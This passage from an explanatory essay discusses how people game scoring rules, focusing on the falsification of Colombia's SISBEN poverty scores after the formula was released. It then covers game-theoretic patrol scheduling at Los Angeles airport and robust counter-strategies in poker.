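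Costs can also change after the designer has measured them, for instance if a phone company starts selling unlimited texts. In the two-feature example, suppose the cost of faking the first feature halves from 0.2 to 0.1 and the designer doesn't notice. The strategy-robust rule's error rises from 7.5 to 9.5, still well below the 13 from paying everyone the average. Mistakes about the adversary did much more damage in the filter game, because the adversary there switched abruptly between disguises. In this example people respond gradually, so a moderate error in the costs does moderate damage. A 27-week study could not establish whether real borrowers respond gradually over several years.

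Repeating the whole experiment whenever prices change would be expensive, so the researchers asked 171 people, mostly online survey workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Even so, a rule for income based on the guesses had a predicted error under disclosure of $3.64, compared with $3.88 for the standard rule and $3.59 for the rule based on the experiment. For intelligence, using the guesses made practically no difference.

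## A poverty score in Colombia: what happened when the formula became known

The Nairobi experiment was short and its payments were small, whereas Colombia used one formula for nearly ten years to decide who could get subsidised health insurance. Partway through, the government explained the formula to the local officials who collected the data. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) found that many families then began to score just low enough to qualify.

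### How the score worked

In the early 1990s the Colombian government wanted to direct its growing social spending to the poor. It chose a proxy means test, which estimates how well off a family is from things an interviewer can ask about or see. The system is called SISBEN, from the Spanish for "system of beneficiary selection", and its first version ran from 1994 to 2003.

Interviewers asked about 24 questions on education, housing, utilities, and the household's members and income. Each answer carried a weight, and the weights added up to a score from 0 (poorest) to 100 (richest). Urban families qualified for subsidised health insurance, the main benefit, if they scored 47 or less.

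A small change to a family's record could change the outcome, as the weights in Camacho and Conover's web appendix show. A cement floor added 3.70 points and a dirt floor none, so a family with a cement floor and a score of 49 would drop to 45.3 if someone recorded the floor as dirt. Income counted as a share of the minimum wage. If an official entered a minimum wage twice as high as the real one, a family with 0.28 of the minimum wage per person would appear to have 0.14 and lose 2.18 points, dropping from 49 to 46.8.

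The National Planning Department in Bogotá designed the questionnaire and distributed a computer program that calculated the scores. Municipalities decided when to send interviewers door to door in poorer neighbourhoods, and they processed the answers. Some time after July 1997, the department gave municipal administrators the formula in a training presentation, which it also distributed as a pamphlet.

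### The drop at 47

In a March 2010 draft of the study, Camacho and Conover analyse the records of about 18 million people in towns and cities, roughly 40% of Colombia's population. They look for bunching, an unusual concentration of scores on the favourable side of a threshold. Without manipulation, the number of families should change only gradually from one score to the next, because the scores reflect many small differences between families.

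For each year, they plotted the percentage of interviews at each score and estimated how far the curve drops at 47.

| Year | Estimated drop at 47 |
|---|---|
| **1994** | 0.03 |
| **1995** | 0.08 |
| **1996** | 0.08 |
| **1997** | 0.02 |
| **1998** | 0.87 |
| **1999** | 1.21 |
| **2000** | 1.42 |
| **2001** | 1.68 |
| **2002** | 1.57 |
| **2003** | 1.55 |

None of the first four figures differs significantly from zero, and all the later ones do, at the 1% level.

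Bunching alone does not prove that anyone lied, because a family that knew the formula could have lowered its score by selling its washing machine. But real changes like that should also have shown up in the national household surveys of 1997 and 2003, which asked similar questions and did not affect anyone's benefits. Scores calculated from those surveys show no drop at 47.

### Copied answers and impossible scores

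Someone could have falsified a score by typing a new one over it or by changing the answers behind it. To find out which had happened, Camacho and Conover recalculated every score from the recorded answers. Most matched, and the distribution of recalculated scores also dropped sharply at 47, so most of the false information must have been in the answers. The largest group of mismatches came from the recorded minimum wage, which differed from the official figure in 720 municipalities. Some of these differences may have been honest typing errors. They cannot explain the drop, which remains when the correct wage is used.

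The manipulation was cruder in a few municipalities. Nearly every combination of answers gives a score with at least two decimal places, but four municipalities in one department recorded whole-number scores, all below 47, that the formula could not produce. Eight other municipalities accounted for most of the families whose score components added up to zero, which is very unlikely for a real household.

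The researchers also searched for families in the same municipality and month whose scores matched on all four components. In the places where this was most common, they identified about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half the people in a 1993 national survey, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. Some poor neighbours live in nearly identical conditions, so not every match is fraud. But one municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on one day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, yet all had a score of 31 and the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and their records listed the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk.

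Those 45,000 people add nothing to the drop at 47. A loan applicant has to spend money or effort on every extra point, but a clerk can type answers worth 31 points as easily as answers worth 46. Bunching therefore reveals only the manipulation that stops close to the threshold.

Camacho and Conover themselves estimate a total far higher than 415,000. By their calculation, about three million people had their scores changed between 1994 and 2003, equal to a third of those who should have qualified according to survey data, at a cost of roughly 7% of the health and social security budget. They call this a "back of the envelope" calculation, and it could well be too high. Bottia, Cardona-Sosa and Medina (2012), in *El SISBEN como mecanismo de focalización individual del régimen subsidiado en salud*, point out that families who became poorer asked for a new assessment, while families who became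 richer did not. This would have made the register look poorer than the country even if every answer had been true when given.

### What politicians gained

Local politicians were using the system before they had the formula. Interviews surged before the mayoral elections of 1994 and 1997, when many people believed that an interview alone qualified them for benefits. After 1998 these surges disappeared and the drop at 47 appeared.

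Camacho and Conover explain the switch with a model of a politician who can win votes in two ways. One is to hold a fraction $n$ of all interviews before the election, which pleases people who really qualify. The other is to lower the scores of a fraction $p$ of those who do not. Let $F$ be the share of people who really qualify and $k$ the value to the politician of the votes that benefits bring in. If the two methods cost $\tfrac{\eta}{2}n^2$ and $\tfrac{c}{2}p^2$, the best choices are

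$$n = \frac{kF}{\eta}, \qquad p = \frac{k(1-F)}{c}$$

Knowing the formula makes cheating easier, so $c$ falls and $p$ rises. It doesn't change $n$, so something else must have ended the rush of interviews. The rush probably ended because voters had learned that they needed a low score as well as an interview.

The model also predicts more cheating where elections are close, because each vote is worth more. Colombian mayors could not serve consecutive terms, but they could help their party or run for another office later. Camacho and Conover compared each municipality with itself over time. They found that when the previous election had been closer by one standard deviation, the excess of scores just below 47 was 0.18 standard deviations larger in the six months before the next election. They found no significant link in the preceding six months, or in the same months a year earlier.

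This fits vote-buying, but the estimate rests on only 132 observations. The corresponding figure for a year earlier was 0.07, and the difference from 0.18 could easily be chance. Municipalities with more community organisations and newspaper readers had slightly less bunching, though they probably differ from the rest in many other ways.

### Did the formula cause the bunching?

Camacho and Conover considered several other explanations. The formula itself might produce more scores just below 47 than just above, so they calculated the scores for all of the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers. They found a smooth curve that peaks near 50. The recession of 1999, when the economy shrank by 4.2%, could also have lowered scores by making people poorer, but that wouldn't explain a drop at 47, and the drop had already appeared in 1998.

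The evidence also counts against two other explanations, that municipalities became better at finding poor families and that poorer municipalities interviewed later. The mix of neighbourhoods within municipalities stayed fairly constant, and the municipalities interviewing in later years were no poorer than the earlier ones. In one large municipality with a sharp drop after 1998, the blocks visited later had been no worse off than those visited earlier, according to census data.

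Repeated interviews could produce a drop without any lying. If families just above 47 asked for another assessment and those just below did not, ordinary variation in the answers would move some families under the line and leave them there. But most households had only one interview, so this probably explains little of the drop.

The evidence that people falsified scores is therefore strong, but it is less clear that releasing the formula caused them to do it, because every municipality could learn the formula at about the same time. People may also have had more reason to falsify scores simply because a low score had become more valuable. Voters were finding out that the score mattered, and according to the ILO's *Colombia* (2015), a briefing from the United Nations labour agency, the planning department instructed all municipalities to adopt SISBEN in 1997, and the system has since become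 mandatory for all social programmes.

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate these changes. Random assignment could have, as in Nairobi, where researchers chose at random who would see a formula. If the department had sent its pamphlet to a random half of municipalities in 1997 and to the rest in 2000, voters' knowledge and the value of a low score would have been about the same in both halves, so any difference in bunching would have shown the effect of the formula. Even without such an experiment, the release very likely contributed, because an excess of scores at exactly 47 requires someone who knows how answers turn into scores, and the excess appeared within months of the government explaining this. How much of the later growth the release caused is unclear.

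### Why secrecy does little against officials

Some families certainly lied. Camacho and Conover mention stories of people hiding possessions and borrowing children, because a household with more children scored lower. But 45,000 identical interviews must have involved someone who handled the records.

It is difficult to keep a secret from officials like these. At least 785 municipalities ran the system, and each needed the program that turned answers into scores. An official with that program could presumably have changed one answer after another until the score fell below 47, without seeing the weights. Keeping the weights secret would then have protected the score from the public but not from these officials, who were best placed to abuse it.

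Tightening the threshold, as a lender can when it expects gaming, would not have helped either. An official who is inventing answers can just as easily invent ones that produce a lower score, so a stricter threshold would mainly have excluded poor families whose interviewers were honest.

### A secret formula and tighter controls

Colombia began replacing the system in 2003. The second version had a new questionnaire and a new formula, which the government kept secret. According to a policy note that the Universidad de los Andes published in April 2010, the planning department also dropped income, which was easy to falsify, and gave most weight to the official classification of the family's housing. It checked the data in a single national database, and the government set rules for interviews during election campaigns.

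Bottia and colleagues examined the new scores in Bogotá and saw no bunching at the thresholds in 2003 or 2005. Interviews did not surge before the October 2003 elections either, but the city had suspended interviewing for that period. The recorded scores also closely matched those the researchers calculated from the formula, which they knew but left out of their paper.

People who do not know the formula cannot aim for a score just below the line. To manipulate their scores, they have to understate everything, which lowers scores without making them bunch. The curve would therefore look smooth whether manipulation had stopped or had only become less precise. The government also changed the formula and the controls when it introduced secrecy, so the smooth curve cannot be credited to secrecy alone. For the same reason, the figures cannot be used to estimate a "price of opacity" like the one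 researchers have calculated for lenders.

Families could guess which way to lie without knowing the formula, since a refrigerator obviously counts against a claim to be poor. To measure such lying, Bottia and colleagues matched 2,160 Bogotá households to a separate survey that had no bearing on benefits. In the survey, 8,259 people lived in homes with an indoor toilet. The SISBEN records listed 883 of them as having no indoor toilet, while only 93 people had the opposite discrepancy. An interviewer can check where a toilet is, so the researchers suspect that some interviewers helped the households. Better-off households tended to gain more from these discrepancies.

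The table in Bottia and colleagues' paper suggests that about 5% of the households with subsidised insurance got in by misreporting, rather than the roughly 17% they conclude. SISBEN placed 18 of the 351 insured households in a level that qualified when the survey placed them in one that did not. To reach 17%, Bottia and colleagues took the share of insured households that SISBEN placed in a lower level than the survey did, about 21%, and subtracted the 4% that it placed in a higher one. But about two-thirds of the households that SISBEN placed lower were in level 2 according to the survey and level 1 according to SISBEN, and both levels qualified. The 5% figure is also rough, because the matched households were not a random sample and the two interviews could be many months apart.

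### Changing the formula again

The Universidad de los Andes note finds the second version more resistant to manipulation than the first, but reports signs that people had begun to tamper with the housing classification. The third version replaced that classification with other measures. It also let each social programme choose its own threshold, so people no longer had a single number to aim for. The note argues that regularly renewing the formula is the most important safeguard, because politicians, interviewers and families all learn how to get around one that stays the same.

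Keeping the register up to date need not cost much compared with the benefits at stake. Bottia and colleagues estimate the cost at about 30 billion pesos a year. In 2008 subsidised insurance covered more than 21 million people at 242,370 pesos each, so updating the register would have cost about 0.6% as much as the insurance. Yet the IDB, a development bank for Latin America, reports that the records collected in 2011 went out of date because new data cost so much, and that the next round of interviews did not begin until 2018.

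That round introduced the fourth version, which estimates how much a household can earn as well as its living conditions. The IDB describes the model as quantile gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision rules. Such a model has no short table of weights to print in a pamphlet, but an official who could run it could still test how different answers change the score.

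The fourth version also relies less on what interviewers write down. According to Fundación Karisma, a Colombian digital-rights group, the government now compares people's answers with 34 public and private databases. This can expose a false answer from a family or an official, even if both know the formula. But it depends on another record of the same fact, which is more likely to exist for a salary than for a dirt floor.

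## Airport patrols: a published strategy with random moves

Once Colombian officials understood the poverty formula, they knew exactly what a family's record had to contain. A police force can't keep its patrols secret either, because anyone can stand outside an airport and watch. But it can reveal how often it guards each place without revealing where it will be tomorrow.

Researchers model patrol scheduling as a security game, in which a defender has too few guards for the targets and commits to a probability of covering each one. An attacker watches, then chooses a target. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) describes a program based on this idea. Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using it in August 2007 to place vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and that November to assign dog teams to terminals.

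### How ARMOR chooses a patrol

The police had previously alternated their checkpoints, so one in use today would be closed tomorrow. Anyone who watched for a few days could work out the pattern. Asking officers to improvise would not have helped much, because people who try to choose at random tend to fall into habits.

ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes) starts with two payoffs, one for the police and one for the attacker, for every combination of guarded road and attacked road. The payoffs depend on how much damage an attacker could do from the attacked road, how capable the attacker is, and how likely a checkpoint there is to catch them. Checkpoints are less likely to catch an attacker when traffic is heavy. The game is not zero-sum, since even an attacker who gets caught may benefit from the publicity.

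The police don't know whether they face a well-financed terrorist group or an amateur, so the model includes several types of attacker, with a probability $p^l$ for type $l$. Let $x_i$ be the probability that the police choose patrol $i$, and let $R^l_{ij}$ and $C^l_{ij}$ be the payoffs to the police and to an attacker of type $l$ who attacks target $j$. ARMOR solves

$$\max_x\ \sum_l p^l \sum_i x_i R^l_{i\,j_l} \quad\text{subject to}\quad j_l \in \arg\max_j \sum_i x_i C^l_{ij}$$

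Every type of attacker sees the same probabilities but picks the target that suits it best. Pita and colleagues' largest game, built for the dog teams, gave the police 784 possible patrols. Their solver handled four types within 80 seconds, while an older method could not finish with three types in 20 minutes.

The solution is a list of patrols with a probability for each. In one illustration, the police have two checkpoints for three roads, A, B and C, and C matters least. The program might give the pair A and B a probability of 70%, and the pairs A and C and B and C 15% each. For each time slot, the computer draws one pair according to these probabilities. The coverage probability, the chance that a given road has a checkpoint, is then 85% for A and for B, and 30% for C.

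Officers can overrule the draw, for example when they have intelligence about a particular road. If they forbid a checkpoint on C, the program has to choose A and B every time, and an attacker can count on C having no checkpoint. ARMOR warns officers when their changes badly distort the probabilities, but the officers make the decision.

### Two terminals and one dog team

Suppose an airport has a large terminal, a small one and one dog team. The police lose nothing if the team is at the terminal that gets attacked.

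| | Attacker's gain if unguarded | Attacker's gain if guarded | Police loss if unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Large terminal** | 10 | −5 | 20 |
| **Small terminal** | 5 | −5 | 5 |

If the team is at the large terminal with probability $c$, the attacker expects

$$\text{large: } 10(1-c) - 5c = 10 - 15c, \qquad \text{small: } 5c - 5(1-c) = 10c - 5$$

At $c = 0.6$, the attacker expects to gain 1 from either terminal. The police lose $20 \times 0.4 = 8$ on average from an attack on the large terminal but only $5 \times 0.6 = 3$ from one on the small terminal, so they should guard the large terminal very slightly more than 60% of the time to make the attacker choose the small one. Any further coverage of the large terminal would only leave the small one more exposed. Splitting the team's time evenly would be much worse, because the attacker would choose the large terminal and the police would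 lose 10 on average.

An attacker who has watched for months may know the 60% exactly and still not know where the dogs will be tomorrow. If they could find out each morning and strike immediately, they would always attack the unguarded terminal. They would gain 7 on average instead of 1, and the police would lose 11. Security games assume that an attack takes too much preparation to launch in response to one morning's observation. That is plausible for a large bomb plot, but less so for someone waiting near the checkpoint with a weapon in their car.

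### What commitment is worth

If the attacker could not watch the police, the two would be playing a simultaneous game. At its Nash equilibrium, the attacker picks the large terminal 20% of the time, so the police lose 4 on average wherever they send the dogs. Being watched reduces the loss to 3, because an attacker who can see the probabilities chooses the small terminal every time.

A leader can even gain by committing to an action they would otherwise never choose. Pita and colleagues give an example in which the leader chooses A or B and the follower chooses C or D. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

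| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

A gives the leader 1 more than B, whatever the follower does. In a simultaneous game the leader therefore plays A, the follower replies with C, and the leader gets 2. A leader who commits to B gets 3, because the follower now prefers D. If the leader instead commits to tossing a coin between A and B, D is still the follower's better reply, and the leader's payoff rises to 3.5. The best commitment is to play A two times out of three, which gives the leader 3.67. If the leader plays A more often than that, the follower switches to C.

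von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove the general result that a leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as their payoffs in the simultaneous game. Besides Nash equilibria, the theorem covers correlated equilibria, in which a trusted go-between draws a pair of actions and privately tells each player which one to take, and neither gains by disobeying.

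Commitment does at least as well for the leader as using the go-between. Across the occasions when the go-between tells the follower to play D, the leader plays some mix of A and B, and D must be a best response to that mix, or the follower would disobey. The same holds for C. The leader can therefore commit permanently to the mix that goes with whichever instruction gives her the higher payoff, and the result cannot be lower than her average payoff over both instructions.

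The guarantee holds only if the follower sees the probabilities, believes them and responds optimally. If several replies are equally good for the follower, the leader may have more than one equilibrium payoff, so von Stengel and Zamir compare the whole set of payoffs under leadership with the set in the simultaneous game. Most of their conclusions do not hold with three or more players.

### When the police need not know whether anyone is watching

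In the two-terminal game, 60% is the right probability whether or not the attacker can watch, and Korzhyk and colleagues show that this is not a coincidence.

Guarding a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, though not necessarily by the same amount. Let $\Delta D_i$ be what the defender gains from having target $i$ guarded when an attack comes, and $\Delta A_i$ what the attacker loses. If the attacker chooses target $i$ with probability $a_i$, the defender's preferences about coverage depend only on the products $a_i\,\Delta D_i$. Now imagine a zero-sum game with the same payoffs for the attacker, who chooses targets with probabilities

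$$\bar a_i \ \propto\ a_i\,\frac{\Delta D_i}{\Delta A_i}$$

The defender ranks coverage plans in the same order in both games. In a zero-sum game, the defender's Nash strategy minimises the attacker's best payoff, so it must do the same in the original game. In the two-terminal example, the attacker's probabilities change from 20% and 80% to 40% and 60%, while the defender's stays at 60%. Any Nash strategy for the defender also forms an equilibrium with any Nash strategy for the attacker. The police therefore can't pick the wrong equilibrium, as the designer of a Nash spam filter could.

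To show that the best commitment is a Nash strategy, suppose it were not, so that it left the attacker's best payoff higher than necessary. The police could instead start from the coverage that minimises this payoff, then reduce coverage slightly at the targets the attacker preferred under the original commitment, just enough to make those targets the most attractive. The attacker would choose among the same targets as before, but they would be better guarded, so the original commitment could not have been the best.

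This argument works only if the police can reduce coverage at one target without affecting others. Korzhyk and colleagues require that a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of it. Los Angeles airport meets this condition because each dog team or checkpoint covers one place. If the guards are interchangeable and the attacker's payoffs meet a minor restriction, only one such strategy exists.

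Air marshals don't meet the condition, because they have to fly complete tours. A marshal could travel as an ordinary passenger on one leg, but would have to convince attackers that they would sit through a hijacking. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with one marshal and two tours of two flights each, where only the flights on the first tour attract the attacker. In a simultaneous game, the marshal always flies the first tour, the attacker picks the flight that the defender least wants attacked, and the defender's payoff is −2. A watched defender should send the marshal on the first tour only half the time. The other flight then remains at least as attractive to the attacker, and the defender's payoff is 9.5.

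If the defender commits to the 50% mix and nobody is watching, an attacker playing its Nash strategy reduces the defender's payoff to −2.5, only half a point worse than the defender's Nash strategy would have done. Using the Nash strategy while being watched gives up 11.5 points, so in this example a defender who is unsure about being watched should almost certainly act as if they are. Cases where the best commitment is not a Nash strategy also seem to be rare. In randomly generated games that broke the condition, the best commitment was nearly always a Nash strategy. When the attacker could hit several targets at once, however, it often was not.

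The theorem assumes a single type of attacker whose payoffs the defender knows. ARMOR, the program that inspired the theorem, used games with up to four types of attacker, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it.

### Attackers who watch for only a few days

Real attackers are more likely to watch for a while and then guess. Watching costs time and money, and it carries a risk of arrest. An, Kempe and colleagues, in *Security Games with Limited Surveillance* (2012), model an attacker who starts with a belief about the patrols and updates it after $\tau$ observations. If there is one guard and $n$ targets, and the attacker has seen target $i$ guarded $o_i$ times, they estimate its coverage as

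$$\hat c_i = \frac{\alpha_i + 1 + o_i}{\sum_j (\alpha_j + 1) + \tau}$$

where a larger $\alpha_i$ means a firmer starting belief.

More watching does not always help the attacker. Suppose two targets are worth 1 and 0.99, one guard can protect either, and the attacker starts with no idea which is guarded more often. An attacker who looks once always attacks the target they saw unguarded, and the defender can hold the expected loss to about 0.50. An attacker who looks twice will sometimes see each target guarded once, conclude that coverage is equal, and attack the slightly more valuable target. The defender can then reduce the expected loss to 0.47 by guarding that target more often, but this requires knowing exactly how many times the attacker looked.

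An and colleagues used 100 random games, with five targets, one guard and payoffs between −100 and 100, to measure how much the defender loses by assuming the wrong number of observations. The table shows the loss in points compared with knowing the true number.

| Attacker's observations | Defender assumes 1 | Defender assumes 5 | Defender assumes 10 | Defender assumes full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
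| **1** | 0 | 11.6 | 21.3 | 49.3 |
| **5** | 23.4 | 0 | 8.2 | 35.9 |
| **10** | 41.0 | 21.7 | 0 | 26.2 |

Planning for a fully informed attacker was usually the most harmful mistake, though assuming the attacker had made one observation was worse when it had made ten. Overestimating the number of observations by a few did less harm than underestimating it. The tailored strategy also did better in simulations that used the real payoffs for dog patrols at Los Angeles airport.

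These gains depend a lot on how slowly the simulated attacker learns. In the standard set-up, every $\alpha_i$ is 10, so the attacker starts as if they had already seen each of the five targets guarded 11 times. Ten real observations then make up only 10/65, or about 15%, of their estimate. The attacker still believes that the guard treats all targets alike, and the defender, who knows this, guards the targets that an attacker with this belief will choose. The defender had less to gain when the attacker's starting belief came from solving a zero-sum version of the game.

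Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion for zero-sum games. The usual strategy guarantees the defender the value of the game against anyone, so an attacker with poor information can only do worse than a well-informed one. The defender may still miss a chance to exploit that attacker's ignorance. If payoffs run from −1 to 1 and $m$ guards can each cover up to $d$ targets, the missed gain against an attacker with $k$ observations is at most

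$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(mdk+1)}{k}} + \frac{2}{mdk+1}$$

For one guard and one target at a time, the bound is 0.17 after 1,000 observations but 0.88 after 20, which is nearly half the range of possible payoffs. The bound is therefore weak for an attacker who watches for three weeks. The true gap could be far smaller. In the game that Blum and colleagues construct to show that the bound has nearly the right dependence on $k$, they prove a gap of only about 0.03 after 20 observations.

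They also give an extreme example of how much a defender can gain from an attacker's ignorance. Suppose there are 100 equally valuable targets and one guard. The best public strategy covers each target 1% of the time, so it stops one attack in a hundred. Now suppose the attacker looks once, assumes the guard is always where they saw it, and attacks the first target on the list that seems unguarded. The defender can toss a coin each day to decide whether to guard target 1 or target 2. The attacker sees one of them guarded and attacks the other, so the guard stops half the attacks.

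The trick soon becomes impractical as the attacker looks more times. The same construction requires the defender to cover three targets at once to fool an attacker who looks twice, and about 69 billion to fool one who looks 20 times. An attacker who suspected the trick could also attack target 57.

In games that are not zero-sum, Blum and colleagues find that the missed gain can be close to 0.5 even after many observations, which is consistent with the large gains in the simulations. The case for tailoring patrols to a partly informed attacker therefore depends on having trustworthy payoffs that are not zero-sum. The simpler strategy may well be good enough for some later patrol systems, which use zero-sum payoffs. The attacker may also decide how long to watch. In *Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution* (2013), An, Brown and colleagues model an attacker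 who weighs the payoff lost by making each further observation against what they might learn from it.

All these defenders benefit because the attacker doesn't know how often they guard each place. The plainclothes unit in Guo and colleagues' example instead hid the number of guards on duty, which can work even against an attacker who reasons perfectly.

### People who misread the odds

An attacker with perfect information may still respond badly to it. Someone who isn't sure how to read a set of probabilities tends to treat the options as more equal than they are. In the two-terminal game, suppose the attacker's impression of the coverage lies halfway between the truth and an even split:

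$$c' = \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,c$$

When the police guard the large terminal 60% of the time, this attacker thinks they guard it 55% of the time and attacks it, so the police lose 8 points instead of 3. To keep this attacker at the small terminal, the police must guard the large one just over 70% of the time. The same coverage also works against an attacker who perceives it correctly but will settle for any target whose payoff is within 2.5 points of the best.

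| Time at the large terminal | Loss to an exact attacker | Loss to an attacker who misjudges coverage | Loss to an attacker who always picks the large terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Just over 60% (Stackelberg)** | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| **Just over 70% (allows for mistakes)** | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6 |
| **80% (worst case)** | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The 70% strategy gives up half a point against an exact attacker to save 4.5 points against a muddled one. But allowing for too much confusion defeats the purpose. Suppose an attacker misjudges coverage in this way and also settles for a second-best target within 2.5 points of the best. The police could keep him at the small terminal only by guarding the large one 90% of the time. They would then lose 4.5 points, while the worst-case strategy never loses more than 4.

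Pita and four co-authors built both allowances into a method called COBRA and tested it on people in *Robust Solutions to Stackelberg Games* (2010). They turned the airport problem into a treasure game in which three pirates guarded eight doors. Each participant chose a door to rob, knowing the rewards and penalties for both sides at every door. The experiment used four sets of payoffs and four levels of information: participants saw none, five or 20 of the pirates' past placements, or learned the exact probabilities. The 218 participants played 2,960 games.

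The pirates followed one of six strategies: three versions of the new method, COBRA, the exact Stackelberg strategy, the worst-case strategy or an even split. The version of COBRA that allowed for both misjudged probabilities and imprecise choices earned the pirates significantly more than the existing strategies. The exact Stackelberg strategy was optimal only against an opponent who judged probabilities correctly and chose precisely, which most people don't do. With the worst-case strategy, the pirates gave up the chance to steer robbers towards the doors where a robbery did the least harm.

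The experiment supports allowing for ordinary human error, but it is harder to decide how much to allow. An and colleagues point out that COBRA's settings have to be tuned by hand, and settings that work against volunteers robbing imaginary pirates in an experiment may not work against a terrorist cell that has spent a year planning one attack. Such a group would probably make fewer careless mistakes, but it might also care about things the payoffs leave out, such as the symbolism of a particular airline.

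### What the airport's experience can tell

Pita and colleagues compared ARMOR with an even split of patrols and found large differences in score. On one Friday, three dog teams placed with ARMOR's probabilities scored 1.37, while six teams spread evenly scored −1.47. But these scores come from the model, with simulated attackers who respond exactly as it assumes. The best strategy in a model cannot score below an even split in the same model, so the comparison measures how much the weighting matters if the payoffs are right. ARMOR's probabilities hardly changed as the assumed share of one attacker type rose from 10% to 90%, so they did not depend much on guesses about who the attackers were.

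Checkpoint records show that an attacker could learn little from a short visit. In one week, the police never used checkpoint 4 during a given shift and used checkpoint 2 less than 5% of the time. The next week, during the same shift, they used checkpoint 4 about 14% of the time and checkpoint 2 about 24%. An attacker who watched only the first week and then chose the road past checkpoint 4 would have underestimated the risk.

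The police liked the program, which also saved them the work of drawing up schedules. They made several arrests at checkpoints it had scheduled, mostly of people trying to bring weapons into the airport by car. Pita and colleagues do not credit ARMOR with these arrests, since nobody knows how many the old alternating schedule would have produced over the same months. Even a rise in arrests would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the checkpoints were in better places or that fewer people were being deterred.

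Air marshals and the US Coast Guard also adopted schedules based on security games, so agencies evidently found them practical. Their effect on terrorists is much harder to establish, because attacks on any one airport are so rare that years without one would be likely under almost any schedule. An airport could learn something by choosing at random each week between ARMOR's schedule and an even split, then counting the weapons found under each. But the trial would mostly measure the effect on smugglers and careless gun owners, few of whom are likely to have studied the checkpoints for weeks.

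## Guessing games, poker and Go: when to depart from the safe strategy

Two poker players may face each other for thousands of hands, and each can study the other's habits, whereas airport police hardly ever meet an attacker. An equilibrium strategy keeps a player safe against any opponent but may win little from a weak one. To win more, the player has to depart from it, and an opponent who notices can exploit the departure.

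### Paper against someone who likes rock

Suppose the winner of each round of rock-paper-scissors takes one point from the loser. A player who chooses uniformly at random averages 0 points a round against any opponent, which is the value of the game. If the opponent plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, a player can do better by always playing paper. Paper beats rock and loses to scissors, so it earns an average of $\tfrac12 - \tfrac14 = 0.25$ points a round. But if the opponent switches to always playing scissors, the player who keeps playing paper loses 1 point every round.

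A strategy's exploitability is how much it loses, relative to the value of the game, against an opponent who knows it and best-responds. It is 0 for uniform play and 1 for always playing paper. A player can mix the two by playing paper with probability $w$ and choosing uniformly otherwise. The mix earns $0.25w$ against the rock-lover and has an exploitability of $w$. If the opponent turns out to be the one who plays scissors with probability $q$, the player expects

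$$w\,\big[0.25(1-q) - q\big] = w\,(0.25 - 1.25q)$$

Always playing paper therefore beats uniform play only if $q$ is below 1/5. Because $w$ multiplies the whole expression, no mix of the two has a higher average than both. A player might still choose a mix to limit the possible loss, especially if they have little idea what $q$ is.

There are better compromises than this straight line, though.

| Strategy | Against the rock-lover | Against the best counter |
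|---|---|---|
| **Uniform** | 0 | 0 |
| **Half uniform, half always paper** | 0.125 | −0.5 |
| **Rock 1/3, paper 2/3, no scissors** | 0.167 | −0.333 |
| **Always paper** | 0.25 | −1 |

The mix without scissors earns more and risks less than the half-and-half mix. Scissors is the worst move against an opponent who favours rock, so the player gains most by shifting probability from scissors to paper. Keeping some rock protects the player if the opponent switches to scissors.

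### Restricted Nash responses

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, found a way to calculate such compromises in games as large as poker. The player starts with a model of the opponent, $\sigma_{\text{fix}}$, which may be wrong. They then imagine an opponent who has to follow the model with probability $p$ and can otherwise do anything. The player's equilibrium strategy in this modified game is a restricted Nash response. In a zero-sum game it solves

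$$\max_{\sigma}\ \Big\{p\,u(\sigma,\sigma_{\text{fix}}) + (1-p)\min_{\sigma'} u(\sigma,\sigma')\Big\}$$

where $u$ is the player's expected payoff. At $p=0$ this is worst-case play, and at $p=1$ it is a best response to the model. Against the rock-lover, the answer is uniform play when $p$ is below 2/3, the mix without scissors when $p$ is between 2/3 and 8/9, and always paper when $p$ is higher. Always playing paper is thus the best choice only if the chance of being countered is below 1/9, even though it beats uniform play up to 1/5.

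Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy earns more against the model than the restricted response does without also being more exploitable. Suppose the restricted response has exploitability $\varepsilon$ and the game has value $v$. When the imagined opponent is free to choose, they hold the player to $v-\varepsilon$. Any other strategy with exploitability of at most $\varepsilon$ would earn at least that much then. If it also earned more against the model, it would do better in the modified game, so the restricted response would not be an equilibrium strategy.

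The player can set $p$ to reflect how much they trust the model, or adjust it until the exploitability reaches a level they can accept.

### Seven poker programs

Johanson and colleagues tested the method on two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. The game has about $9\times10^{17}$ states, so they used a simplified version for their calculations that treats similar hands as identical. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who always folds loses 750. Luck matters so much that a player who is better by 10 needs over a million hands to be 95% sure of being ahead.

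They modelled seven existing programs, typically after watching each play five million hands. For each, they computed a best response and a restricted Nash response, setting $p$ so that the restricted response's exploitability was about 100 in the simplified game. The table shows how each strategy did against the program it was built for and, on average, against seven others. The last two columns give the results of a near-equilibrium program against the same opponents.

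| Program modelled | Best response: target | Best response: others | Restricted: target | Restricted: others | Near-equilibrium: target | Near-equilibrium: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PsOpti4** | 137 | −167 | 85 | 37 | 36 | 59 |
| **A60** | 2,170 | −472 | 582 | 7 | 93 | 51 |
| **A80** | 1,048 | −318 | 293 | 11 | 41 | 58 |
| **S1399** | 118 | −30 | 112 | 50 | 68 | 54 |

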